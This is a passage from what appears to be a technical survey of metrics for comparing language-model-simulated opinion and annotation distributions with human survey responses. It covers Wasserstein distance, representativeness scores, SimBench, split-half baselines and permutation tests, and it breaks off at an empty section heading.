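Many questions have options such as "neither", "unsure" or "refused". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare models with American survey respondents. It numbers the ordered options 1, 2, 3 and so on, and puts a final "neither" at the average of the rest. For "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", this gives 1, 2 and 1.5. The placement suits a respondent who sees as much good as bad, but not one who has no opinion.

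They left out "refused" because it has no obvious position on the scale, and compared refusal rates separately. The human rate was about 1.5%, while the nine models ranged from 1.8% to 21%, a difference that the distance alone would have hidden. *MetaPersona* (2026) likewise drops "unsure" from a question about attitudes to AI. The data code it as 6 on a scale of 1 to 5, so including it would treat "unsure" as the most extreme opinion.

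Raters may also hesitate between two labels. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, lets raters choose the boundary between two of the four levels and splits each such vote equally between the two.

When the labels have no order at all, the Wasserstein distance is meaningless because it depends on the arbitrary order in which they are listed. Suppose all humans label a text "anger" and all simulated annotators label it "joy". The distance is 2 if the list of emotions runs anger, fear, joy, but 1 if it runs anger, joy, fear. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, raise this as a general objection, since the options of a multiple-choice question often have no meaningful distance between them. The objection applies less to their own test questions, which come from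 Santurkar and colleagues' survey data, where the options are typically ordered.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of two that Hong and colleagues use, also depends on the order of the options. Its statistic is the largest single difference between cumulative shares, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up all the differences. Simulators A and B both have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.1, because A's only difference and the largest of B's three are both 0.1. Hong and colleagues also object that a distance means little without a baseline. This applies to every measure here, and the section on sampling error discusses it along with corrections based on random permutation.

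For unordered labels, a researcher can set the distance between each pair, for example 0.5 between anger and fear and 1 between either and joy. The cumulative shortcut no longer works in general, so a computer has to search for the set of moves with the smallest total distance, and the score depends on distances that the researcher made up. If every pair of different labels is 1 apart, the result is the total variation distance. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the others.

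### Scales of different lengths

A raw Wasserstein distance ranges from 0 to the number of labels minus one, so its maximum is 3 for four labels and 9 for ten. The usual way to normalize it is to divide by this maximum. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) divides by 9, and *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) does the equivalent for five classes. After normalization, simulators A and B score 0.033 and 0.1.

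However, the divisor has to be the scale's actual length. When "neither" sits at 1.5 between options at 1 and 2, the scale has three options but is only one unit long. Santurkar and colleagues describe their divisor as the largest possible distance, which would be 1 here, but their formula uses the number of options minus one, which would be 2 and would halve every score on such a question.

Averaging raw distances over questions gives long scales more weight and can reverse a ranking:

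| | Yes/no question, raw | Ten-point question, raw | Average, raw | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second simulator | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The first simulator scores better on the raw average even though it gets half the answers wrong on the yes/no question. *MetaPersona* reports raw distances and warns readers to compare them only within a task.

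The same caution applies to the raw distances in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which gave models a set of laboratory experiments on business decisions. Llama 3.3 70B had a raw distance of 35.05 for the number of units a shopkeeper orders and 0.19 for whether a customer buys a product. Demand in the first experiment ranged from 1 to 300, so dividing by the range of 299 gives 0.12. The second is a yes/no decision with a range of 1, so its distance stays at 0.19 and is the larger error after rescaling.

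When answers have no upper limit, the Wasserstein distance can't be divided by the length of the scale, and a few absurdly large answers can dominate the result. In an experiment where sellers set the lowest price they would accept at an auction with seven bidders, Llama's distance was 17.4 at a temperature of 1 and 6 × 10²⁰ at a temperature of 1.5.

Even on a fixed scale, the worst possible score after division differs between items. A score of 1 requires all humans to choose one end of the scale and all simulated annotators to choose the other. On the comment about voting, the worst possible simulator always answers "very harmful" and scores 0.6. If all humans chose the midpoint of a five-point scale, no simulator could do worse than 0.5. Items on which people give moderate answers therefore tend to make simulators look better than they are.

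### Wrong average or wrong spread

The Wasserstein distance does not show the direction of an error. Simulators B and C both score 0.3, but B is too severe and C is too lenient. The differences in mean and standard deviation help to tell such errors apart. In the table, a positive difference means the simulator's value is higher than the human one.

| | Wasserstein distance | Difference in means | Difference in standard deviations |
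|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.07 |
| Simulator B | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.04 |
| Simulator C | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.34 |

The difference in means is never larger than the Wasserstein distance. The two are equal here because each simulator's labels all have to move in the same direction. When some labels have to move up and others down, the movements cancel in the mean but add up in the distance.

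Zhang and colleagues used these two differences to find out what models get wrong. Their human data came from a large replication of well-known experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, prices and queues. They ran nine of the experiments on 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, but no dedicated reasoning models. They adapted the instructions from the human ones and collected as many simulated observations as the human study had. The stronger models often reproduced the original findings (Qwen 2.5 72B did so in seven of the nine experiments), but the distributions of their answers differed substantially from the human ones.

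For Llama 3.3 70B, incorrect spread was the main source of error in most conditions and made up more than 70% of the distance in four experiments. An incorrect average was the main source in two others, and the remaining three were mixed. In one of the four experiments where spread was the main problem, participants ordered stock before knowing the demand, buying at 3 francs a unit and selling at 12. Human orders covered a wide range, while even the strong models kept choosing the same few quantities.

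The two kinds of error responded to different remedies. Asking Llama to explain its reasoning first mostly shifted the average. In another stock-ordering experiment, this raised the average order under one payment scheme from 7.9 to 9.5 units, closer to the human level. However, the spread improved in only some of the nine experiments. Part of the missing spread is variation in a single participant's choices over many rounds, and simulated participants that justified repeating the same action tended to be further from the human spread. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings helped more consistently, reducing the distance for Qwen 2.5 32B by 12% to 76%, although very high temperatures produced many unusable answers.

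The 70% figure is only a rough guide, because the two differences do not add up to the Wasserstein distance. For simulator A, the differences are 0.1 and 0.07, but the distance is 0.1. Converting them to percentages requires a further rule, which the paper does not state. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the difference in means, the difference in standard deviations and the normalised distance separately.

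The 2-Wasserstein distance is a variant that squares the gaps between the ranked pairs before averaging them. Its square is exactly the sum of the squared difference in means, the squared difference in standard deviations, and a remainder for shape. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) applied this breakdown to simulated participants in four collections of survey and experimental data. Shape accounted for a median of 29% to 33% of the squared distance in three collections and 60% in the fourth, which had only four items. Shifting and stretching a simulator's answers to correct their mean and spread would not correct the difference in shape.

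On short scales, some of the shape component comes from the scale itself. For simulator A, the squared distance is 0.1, with 0.01 from the mean, 0.004 from the spread and 0.086 from shape. A rating cannot move by a tenth of a step, so one annotator in ten moves a whole step, and the formula counts most of that as a change of shape. *Item-Mean Surrogates* accounts for this by shifting and stretching the human answers to match the model's mean and spread, rounding them back to the scale, and measuring how lopsided the results are on each item. In the largest collection, the lopsidedness of these adjusted answers correlated at 0.63 with that of the original human answers, while the lopsidedness of the model's own answers correlated at −0.03. The models therefore get the shape wrong by more than rounding would explain.

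*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits the ordinary Wasserstein distance into shift and spread, with no remainder. The method compares the ranges that hold the middle 50%, the middle 90% and every other central share of each distribution. If one range lies inside the other, the whole difference counts as spread. If it sticks out at one end, part of the difference counts as shift. This method also behaves oddly on four labels, attributing simulator A's entire distance to reduced spread even though the difference in means is as large as the distance. For short rating scales, the plain differences in mean and standard deviation are easier to interpret, provided nobody treats them as shares of a total.

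### A panel split between the extremes

Suppose half the annotators rate a comment "not harmful" and half rate it "very harmful", so the human distribution is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). A simulator that uses only the two middle labels, with distribution (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), misses the strong disagreement and has no label in common with the humans. But each simulated rating is only one step from the human rating it should match, so the raw distance is 1 and the normalised distance is 0.33.

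| Simulator | Normalised Wasserstein | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the middle (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone "not harmful" (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Equal shares (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Wasserstein distance ranks the simulator whose labels fall in the middle of the scale above one that labels everything "not harmful" and so matches half the panel. The other two measures reverse this ranking. The score of 0.33 also looks better than it is, because the worst possible score against this panel is 0.5.

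Whether this is a fault depends on what a platform wants to measure. The simulator in the middle correctly estimates that 50% of readers find the comment at least moderately harmful, but it estimates that 0% find it very harmful, when the true share is also 50%.

Wasserstein distance also limits the penalty for answers in the middle of a scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, a model that always answers 5 cannot have a normalised distance above 0.56, while one that always answers 10 can reach 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a case of this "fence-sitting". When a model imitated middle-aged American men on a question about religion, it put 90% of its probability on 5, although the human answers were spread over the scale and 37% of them were 10.

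*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 341 people who rated how far they agreed with political statements on a five-point scale. Most of the non-reasoning models chose the midpoint most often, while all the reasoning models chose "strongly disagree" most often. The non-reasoning models had the lower average Wasserstein distance (0.50 against 0.85) but the higher average Kullback-Leibler divergence (0.65 against 0.44). This reversal is due to one model, Gemma 3 4B, which had by far the worst divergence, at 2.57, but came ninth of the 12 by Wasserstein distance. Two random halves of the human sample were only 0.064 apart, so no model came close to matching the humans.

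The standard deviation reveals the problem. It is 1.5 for the polarised panel and 0.5 for the simulator in the middle, while both means are 2.5. Another option is to average the normalised Wasserstein distance with the Jensen-Shannon distance, as *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The simulator in the middle then scores 0.67 and the one that labels everything "not harmful" scores 0.53, which reverses the Wasserstein ranking. However, the equal weights are arbitrary, and readers can't tell from the combined score whether the labels are too far away or merely on the wrong options.

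## Representativeness scores

A representativeness score sums up a simulator's performance on a whole survey in one number, and higher is better. Santurkar and colleagues take the Wasserstein distance on each question, divide it by the length of the scale, subtract the result from one, and average over the questions:

R = (1/n) Σ [1 − W/(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of questions, N is the number of answer options on a question, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and simulated answers. A score of 1 means the distributions match on every question, and 0 is the lowest possible score. On the comment about voting, simulator A scores 0.97, while B and C each score 0.90.

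### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues introduced the score together with OpinionQA, a dataset for finding out whose opinions a language model's answers resemble. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew Research ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. Between 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. Pew also recorded each respondent's party, income, religion and other traits, so the answers can be separated into distributions for 60 demographic groups.

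The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs these questions without assigning them a persona, and recorded the token probabilities of the answer letters. They excluded "refused" and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one, so the score ignores how often a model refuses.

Comparing a model with all respondents gives its overall representativeness, and comparing it with one group, such as Democrats, gives its group representativeness. No model can score 1 for every group, because the groups disagree. The formula can also compare two groups of people, which helps interpret the scores. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the whole population than any of the nine models was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

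In a second test, the models had to answer as members of 22 groups, on 500 questions that divide those groups. The researchers described each group in three ways and, for each question, kept whichever description brought the model closest to the human answers. This favours the models, since someone simulating a new survey couldn't know which description would work best. Even so, the improvements were modest, and models that had represented some groups better than others still did.

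### Why scores bunch near the top

A simulator can score well without any information about people. The table shows how two hypothetical simulators score against four panels on a four-point scale. One gives every option an equal share for every question, and the other always gives the most common human answer.

| Human panel | Equal shares | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half at each end (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.50 |
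| Half on each middle label (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Comment about voting (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Everyone at one end (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The uniform simulator scores 0.83 both when the panel is completely polarised and when everyone is in the middle. Its lowest score is 0.5, when all the humans choose the same end of the scale. This minimum is the same for a scale of any length, because the average distance from one end to evenly spread answers is always half the scale. Real survey answers are usually spread out, so a uniform guess tends to score well above 0.5.

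Scores can be even higher when "neither" is halfway between two opposite answers, because the printed formula then divides by twice the scale's length. Every simulator scores at least 0.5 on such a question, even one that picks the opposite of every human's answer.

These properties help explain a surprising result in OpinionQA. The model ada has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and received no training beyond predicting text. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 has 175 billion and received further training on human feedback. The smaller model scored higher for every political group:

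| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. For example, it chose an answer approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. It therefore lost points in the same way as the simulator that always gives the most common answer. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by sharpening each group's distribution until nearly all of it lay on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's distributions were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates. At least for those groups, its low scores reflect a failure to reproduce disagreement more than a failure to match the most common answer.

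Ada's high scores are harder to explain. Santurkar and colleagues found that models without human-feedback training gave answers closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, and suggested that such models imitate similar pools of internet writers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offer a simpler explanation in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. After this correction, the models without further training gave nearly equal shares to all options, whatever the question.

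If a model's answers are nearly uniform, it will appear closest to the group whose answers are most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA's polls too. Moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers among the groups defined by ideology, income and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found to be poorly represented, had the least even answers among the groups defined by age and marital status. So one group may score higher than another more because its answers are more evenly spread than because the model reflects its views better.

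This doesn't prove that ada itself gave even answers. Without the correction for order, small models strongly favoured whichever option had the letter A. The link between a group's score and the evenness of its answers mostly held without the correction, but ada's lead over text-davinci-003 is still partly unexplained.

### Results from 2026

All nine of those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the score. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, applies it to public opinion in Asia. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports OpinionQA scores for GPT-4.1, a much more capable OpenAI model from 2025, and for versions of it trained further on economic material.

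| Model | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.718 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on politically balanced material | 0.724 | 0.690 |

The last two rows come from a slightly different set of questions, so small differences between them and the first two rows mean little. The gap between GPT-4.1's two scores, 0.047, may be more informative than either score alone. It fell to 0.008 after training on economic material with a right-wing slant and rose to 0.073 after training on material with a left-wing slant.

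Ada's higher score than GPT-4.1 in the table is more likely due to how the scores were obtained than to ada simulating Americans better. All these scores come from token probabilities, which tend to be overconfident in models with further training. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* shows how much the method of obtaining a distribution matters. On 84 questions about American politics, the researchers either asked GPT-4o-mini for 20 individual answers per group or asked it once for the whole distribution. The second method reduced the normalised Wasserstein distance by 0.107 on average, which would raise a representativeness score by the same amount, about as much as the gap between ada and text-davinci-003.

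The bunching also affects newer models. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) used four World Values Survey questions to test models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4 on hundreds of narrowly defined groups, such as employed married women of a certain age and education in one country. They used the same formula, averaged over groups. The median score was 0.832 across 164 combinations of model version, question and read-out. A baseline that gave every group the average answer of all the groups scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. The baseline contains no information about how groups differ, although it does use the survey's own results and so isn't available for a new question.

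*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tests even newer models, but it measures error differently, so its figures can't be converted into representativeness scores. On 15 social science studies, general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had errors of 0.125 to 0.164 in their response distributions, compared with 0.076 for Chiron, a model trained for this purpose on other studies.

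### GlobalOpinionQA and SimBench

GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, extends the approach to other countries. According to Meister and colleagues, its questions come from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. Its score is one minus a Jensen-Shannon measure, so it ignores the order of the answers.

SimBench, from Hu and colleagues, starts from total variation distance (TV) and compares the simulator with a uniform guess:

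S = 100 × (1 − TV(humans, simulator) / TV(humans, uniform guess))

A perfect simulator scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and a simulator further from the human distribution than a uniform guess scores below 0. These scores can rate the same simulators differently, as they do for the comment about voting.

| Simulator | OpinionQA's score | One minus Jensen-Shannon divergence | One minus Jensen-Shannon distance | SimBench's formula |
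|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 33 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 33 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −33 |
| Equal shares | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Always "not harmful" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −300 |

Subtracting the divergence from one makes the bunching worse, since the uniform guess scores 0.98 and simulator A only 0.99. Real simulations can score just as high. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models that stated whole distributions for an American social survey had divergences of 0.011 to 0.023, which would give scores of 0.98 to 0.99. Models that gave one answer at a time had divergences of 0.056 to 0.090 and would still score at least 0.91. Jensen-Shannon also doesn't remove the advantage of groups with evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied GlobalOpinionQA's score to its own surveys.

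SimBench's formula shows when a simulator does no better than a uniform guess, but its denominator is zero if people split exactly evenly over the options. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the distance between the human distribution and a uniform guess, averaged over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.3, simulator A scores 67 instead of 33 on the comment about voting, and the uniform guess scores 50 instead of 0. The uniform guess still averages zero over the dataset, but it scores above zero on items that divide people and below zero on items where they agree. The scores are therefore meaningful as averages but hard to interpret for a single item.

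The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA, ChaosNLI and the DICES safety ratings. The version published at ICLR 2026 covers 45 models, none newer than 2025. It takes label distributions from percentages in the output of instruction-tuned models and from the token probabilities of the others.

| Model | SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 |
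| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | −21.4 |

Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models generally scored higher. Extra reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning.

A score of 40.8 means that the best model removed about two-fifths of the uniform guess's error. In an earlier version of the paper, the model's average total variation distance was 0.197, so subtracting the distance from one would have given a much more impressive 0.80. The score doesn't directly compare the simulator with the uniform guess, so it can't support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. For the comment about voting, the prediction (0.4, 0.2,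 0.28, 0.12) scores only 47 by the original formula, even though its distance is 0.08 from the human distribution and 0.18 from a uniform one.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78 on DICES, 67 on OpinionQA, 46 on ChaosNLI and 44 on GlobalOpinionQA, but −38 on a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the later version, the best models scored only 60 on OpinionQA. All five leading models scored lower, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average, when asked for a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2), although the researchers had chosen questions on which groups differ.

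GPT-4.1 scored 64 on OpinionQA in the earlier version when it stated percentages, so its low representativeness scores from token probabilities seem to be a fault of the read-out. Meister and colleagues' results for GPT-4 also suggest this. Dividing their average distances by that of the uniform guess gives about 37 on SimBench's scale for stated percentages and −52 for token probabilities.

### Whether to match a population at all

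Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe for understanding models and warn developers not to optimise the score indiscriminately. A model may score higher for some group because it has reproduced that group's racist views. Models that imitate each group better could also deepen polarisation if people use them to hear their own opinions repeated.

Optimising the score could also produce misleading improvements. A simulator that always labels the comment about voting "not harmful" scores 0.60. If a developer adjusted it to give every label an equal share, the score would rise to 0.90, even though the simulator would no longer show which label is most common, the only thing it had got right.

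Whether a close match is desirable depends on what the model is for. An assistant that answered factual questions in proportion to public belief would regularly give false answers. A simulated panel, however, is supposed to include views its developers dislike. If 40% of people find the comment about voting harmless, a panel that leaves them out gives a wrong estimate of how readers will react.

Training a model for one of these purposes may make it worse at the other. The five best models in SimBench all scored below the uniform guess on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others for personal gain. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for models to simulate people who violate social norms. The results are compatible with this explanation, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of safety training on this questionnaire.

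Developers also have to decide which population a model should match. OpinionQA weights its respondents to resemble the American public, which may be the wrong reference for labeling a comment that targets a small minority or appears on a website in another country. Survey answers are also an imperfect target because they depend on how questions are worded and what people are willing to admit.

Even an accurate simulation can't replace participation. Hu and colleagues warn that using models in place of people can deprive marginalised communities of a chance to influence decisions that affect them. Meister and colleagues decline to name a score above which a simulator is safe to use, because that depends too much on context.

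## Sampling error, human baselines and trivial baselines

The examples so far have treated the human shares as exact. In practice, they come from a sample of annotators, often a handful, and other annotators would have produced different shares. Suppose a population splits evenly on whether a comment is toxic, and two panels of five people drawn from it label the comment. On average, the panels differ by 0.25 in total variation. They match exactly about a quarter of the time and differ by 0.4 or more about a third of the time. A simulator that scores 0.25 against one of these panels may therefore match it as closely as a second human panel would.

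The distance between simulated and human label distributions means little unless we also know how far apart two groups of humans would be, and how well a simulator would do with no information about the item or the person.

### Why small samples inflate distances

Distances cannot be negative, so chance differences between samples do not cancel out. The table treats the shares for the comment about voting, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), as those of a whole population. It compares the average distance between two panels drawn from that population with the distances of simulators A and C from the true shares.

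| | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels of 5 people | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Two panels of 100 people | 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| Simulator A | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| Simulator C | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.30 |

By all three measures, two panels of five people are further apart than simulator C is from the population, although C never picks "very harmful". Averaging over a thousand items makes the average more stable, but it is still too high.

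For Jensen-Shannon divergence, the size of this bias follows from a short calculation. Let p be a label's share in the population, and let p̂ and q̂ be its shares in samples of n and m people. When the samples are large enough for p̂ and q̂ to be close to p, the divergence in nats is approximately

JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂ − q̂)²/p

The sampling variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n and that of q̂ is p(1 − p)/m, so the expected squared difference between them is p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by p leaves (1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). The shares p add up to one, so over K labels the terms 1 − p add up to K − 1. This gives

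expected JSD ≈ (K − 1)/8 × (1/n + 1/m) nats

With four labels and two panels of 100, the formula gives 0.0075 nats, or 0.011 bits. With panels of five it gives 0.22 bits, which is below the exact value of 0.28 because the approximation assumes larger samples. The bias grows with the number of labels and is inversely proportional to panel size. If a simulator outputs percentages directly, its distribution has no sampling error and the 1/m term disappears. The 1/n term comes from the human sample, so querying the model more often does not reduce it.

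The same reasoning explains the human baseline in ChaosNLI. For two groups of 100 annotators, chance alone should produce an average Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.040 with two labels and 0.063 with three. Nie and colleagues found similar distances between their two groups (0.042 with two labels, 0.061 and 0.070 with three).

### Split-half baselines

When researchers cannot recruit a second group of annotators, they can split the existing group at random into two halves and measure the distance between the halves' label distributions. Repeating the split many times gives an average distance and a range.

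Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this with 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. One measured belief in a just world, the idea that people get what they deserve, and the other measured "gut feelings" towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the model saw the questions together or separately. The table gives the normalised Wasserstein distances, with the range covering the middle 95% of random splits or simulators.

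| | Between human halves | Between simulators and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.36) |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) |

The average simulator was well outside the human range on both scales. The gap is wider than it looks, because smaller samples differ more by chance. Each human half had about 42 people, whereas Cummins compared up to 85 respondents from each simulator with all 85 humans. A perfect simulator would therefore average about 0.035 on the first scale instead of 0.05.

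Some of the 252 simulators fell within the human range, but they would have been hard to identify beforehand. A simulator's match to one scale was not significantly related to its match to the other. Trying many settings and reporting the best one tends to overstate how well that setting would do on a new survey.

Cummins also tested whether the simulators reproduced the correlation between the two scales, which was 0.26 among the humans. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The typical simulator's correlation differed from that of a random half of the humans by 0.26, only slightly more than the other half's did (0.24). The simulators look good here mainly because 42 people give only a rough estimate of a correlation. The simulator that most often came closer than the other half, in 89% of usable splits, received no personal details about the people it imitated.

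The human baseline in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* comes from even fewer people. Only four or five student assistants annotated each batch of passages, so each half contains two or three people at most. On the fine-grained labels, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.35 between human halves and 0.39 between the humans and an ensemble of three models. The gap was wider on the four broad labels (solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed and none), where the corresponding divergences were 0.12 and 0.22.

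Here too the comparison favours the models, because the researchers compared the ensemble with all of a passage's annotators instead of half of them. On an evenly split question with two labels, a group of two people and a group of three differ by an average of 0.375 in total variation, while a group of three and a group of five differ by 0.30. Three additional humans would probably have scored below 0.35, so the ensemble's real shortfall is likely larger than 0.04.

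A simulator can also match the human baseline on single items and still give wrong totals. Chance differences between groups of annotators mostly cancel out over many passages, but a model's errors often go in the same direction. For example, the models in the parliamentary study chose "none" too often. The ensemble's trends in each fine-grained label's share by decade correlated with the human trends at only 0.54 on average.

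They improved this with a correction that needs human labels for only some passages, about a fifth in their test. A regression first predicts the human label shares from the models' labels and the decade. Its errors on the human-labelled passages are then used to adjust the predictions for the rest. The average correlation rose to 0.76, and the typical error in a label's share fell from 8.6 to 4.0 percentage points.

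### Permutation corrections and significance tests

A permutation correction shuffles labels between the two groups to estimate the distance expected by chance, then subtracts it from the observed distance. Suppose three of five humans call a comment toxic and two do not, while all five simulated annotators call it toxic. The total variation distance is 0.4. One then pools the ten labels (eight "toxic" and two "not toxic") and splits them at random into two groups of five. In 44% of splits, both "not toxic" labels land in the same group and the distance is again 0.4. In the rest, each group gets one and the distance is zero. The average over all splits is 0.18, so the corrected distance is 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22.

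*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) applies this correction to the Wasserstein distance. The benchmark tests whether models can produce random values from a known distribution, such as the number of calls reaching a switchboard in an hour. Its 448 problems involve no human annotators, which makes it a clean check of the method. For each problem, it compares 100 values from a model with 10,000 from the true distribution, then shuffles the pooled values 999 times. The z-score is the observed distance minus the average shuffled distance, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances.

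They also ran a random number generator that sampled from the correct distributions. Its uncorrected Jensen-Shannon divergence was still 0.02, but its z-score was −0.08, close to the expected value of zero.

The z-score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference. The same error produces a higher z-score in a larger sample, so z-scores are comparable only between samples of the same size. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the original units.

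When a simulation states percentages rather than producing individual labels, there are no simulated labels to shuffle. One can instead draw many random panels from the stated distribution, each as large as the human panel, and measure each one's distance from that distribution. If the human panel is no further from it than most of the random panels are, the human labels are compatible with the stated percentages.

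Shuffling also provides a significance test. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one. In the example, the p-value is 0.44. By convention, researchers reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same if the p-value is below 0.05.

Hong and colleagues propose using such tests instead of distances. Their main test computes a chi-squared statistic from the human and simulated answer counts, then uses shuffling to estimate how large it would be by chance if both groups had the same distribution. They applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 498 contentious OpinionQA questions as members of various demographic groups. For every group, the test rejected the hypothesis of matching distributions on at least 75% of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The simulation failed more often on divisive questions, from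 about a third of the groups on the least divisive to nearly all of them on the most divisive.

These tests avoid an arbitrary threshold for the distance, but their rejection rates depend on sample size as well as on the model. With 5,000 human and 5,000 simulated answers, a difference between 50% and 52% is significant, although few users of a simulator would care about it. A test is also less likely to detect the same error in a group with fewer respondents, so a small group can appear better represented merely because it is small.

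### When a test finds no difference

In the shuffling example, the simulator missed the 40% minority entirely, yet the p-value of 0.44 gives no reason to reject it. With 50 human and 50 simulated annotators in the same proportions, the p-value would be below one in a million. The simulator's error is the same size in both cases, but five annotators are too few to detect it.

Abaskohi and colleagues' results show the same effect in real models. The researchers count a model as passing a problem if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not reject its values at a very lenient threshold of 0.0001. The table gives the percentage of problems that three of the models they tested passed at different sample sizes.

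| Model | 2 values | 20 values | 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 94.9 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 63.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 33.8 | 4.7 |

With two values per problem, all three models look almost perfect and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is ahead of Nemotron. With 100 values per problem, Claude fails nearly every problem. A study with two or three annotators per item that reports "no significant difference from humans" may simply have had too few annotators to detect one.

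To show that a simulator is good enough, one has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts with the largest difference that would be acceptable, and the simulator passes only if the data rule out anything larger. Suppose a simulator says that 50% of people find a comment toxic and an error of up to ten percentage points is acceptable. Even if exactly half the annotators call it toxic, it takes about 68 of them to rule out a larger error at the usual 5% level. With five annotators, the margin of error is about 37 points. Few datasets have 68 labels per item, so in most of them one can only establish equivalence for an average over many items. (The next section discusses how the number of annotators needed varies with the measure.)

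### Leaving out one annotator at a time

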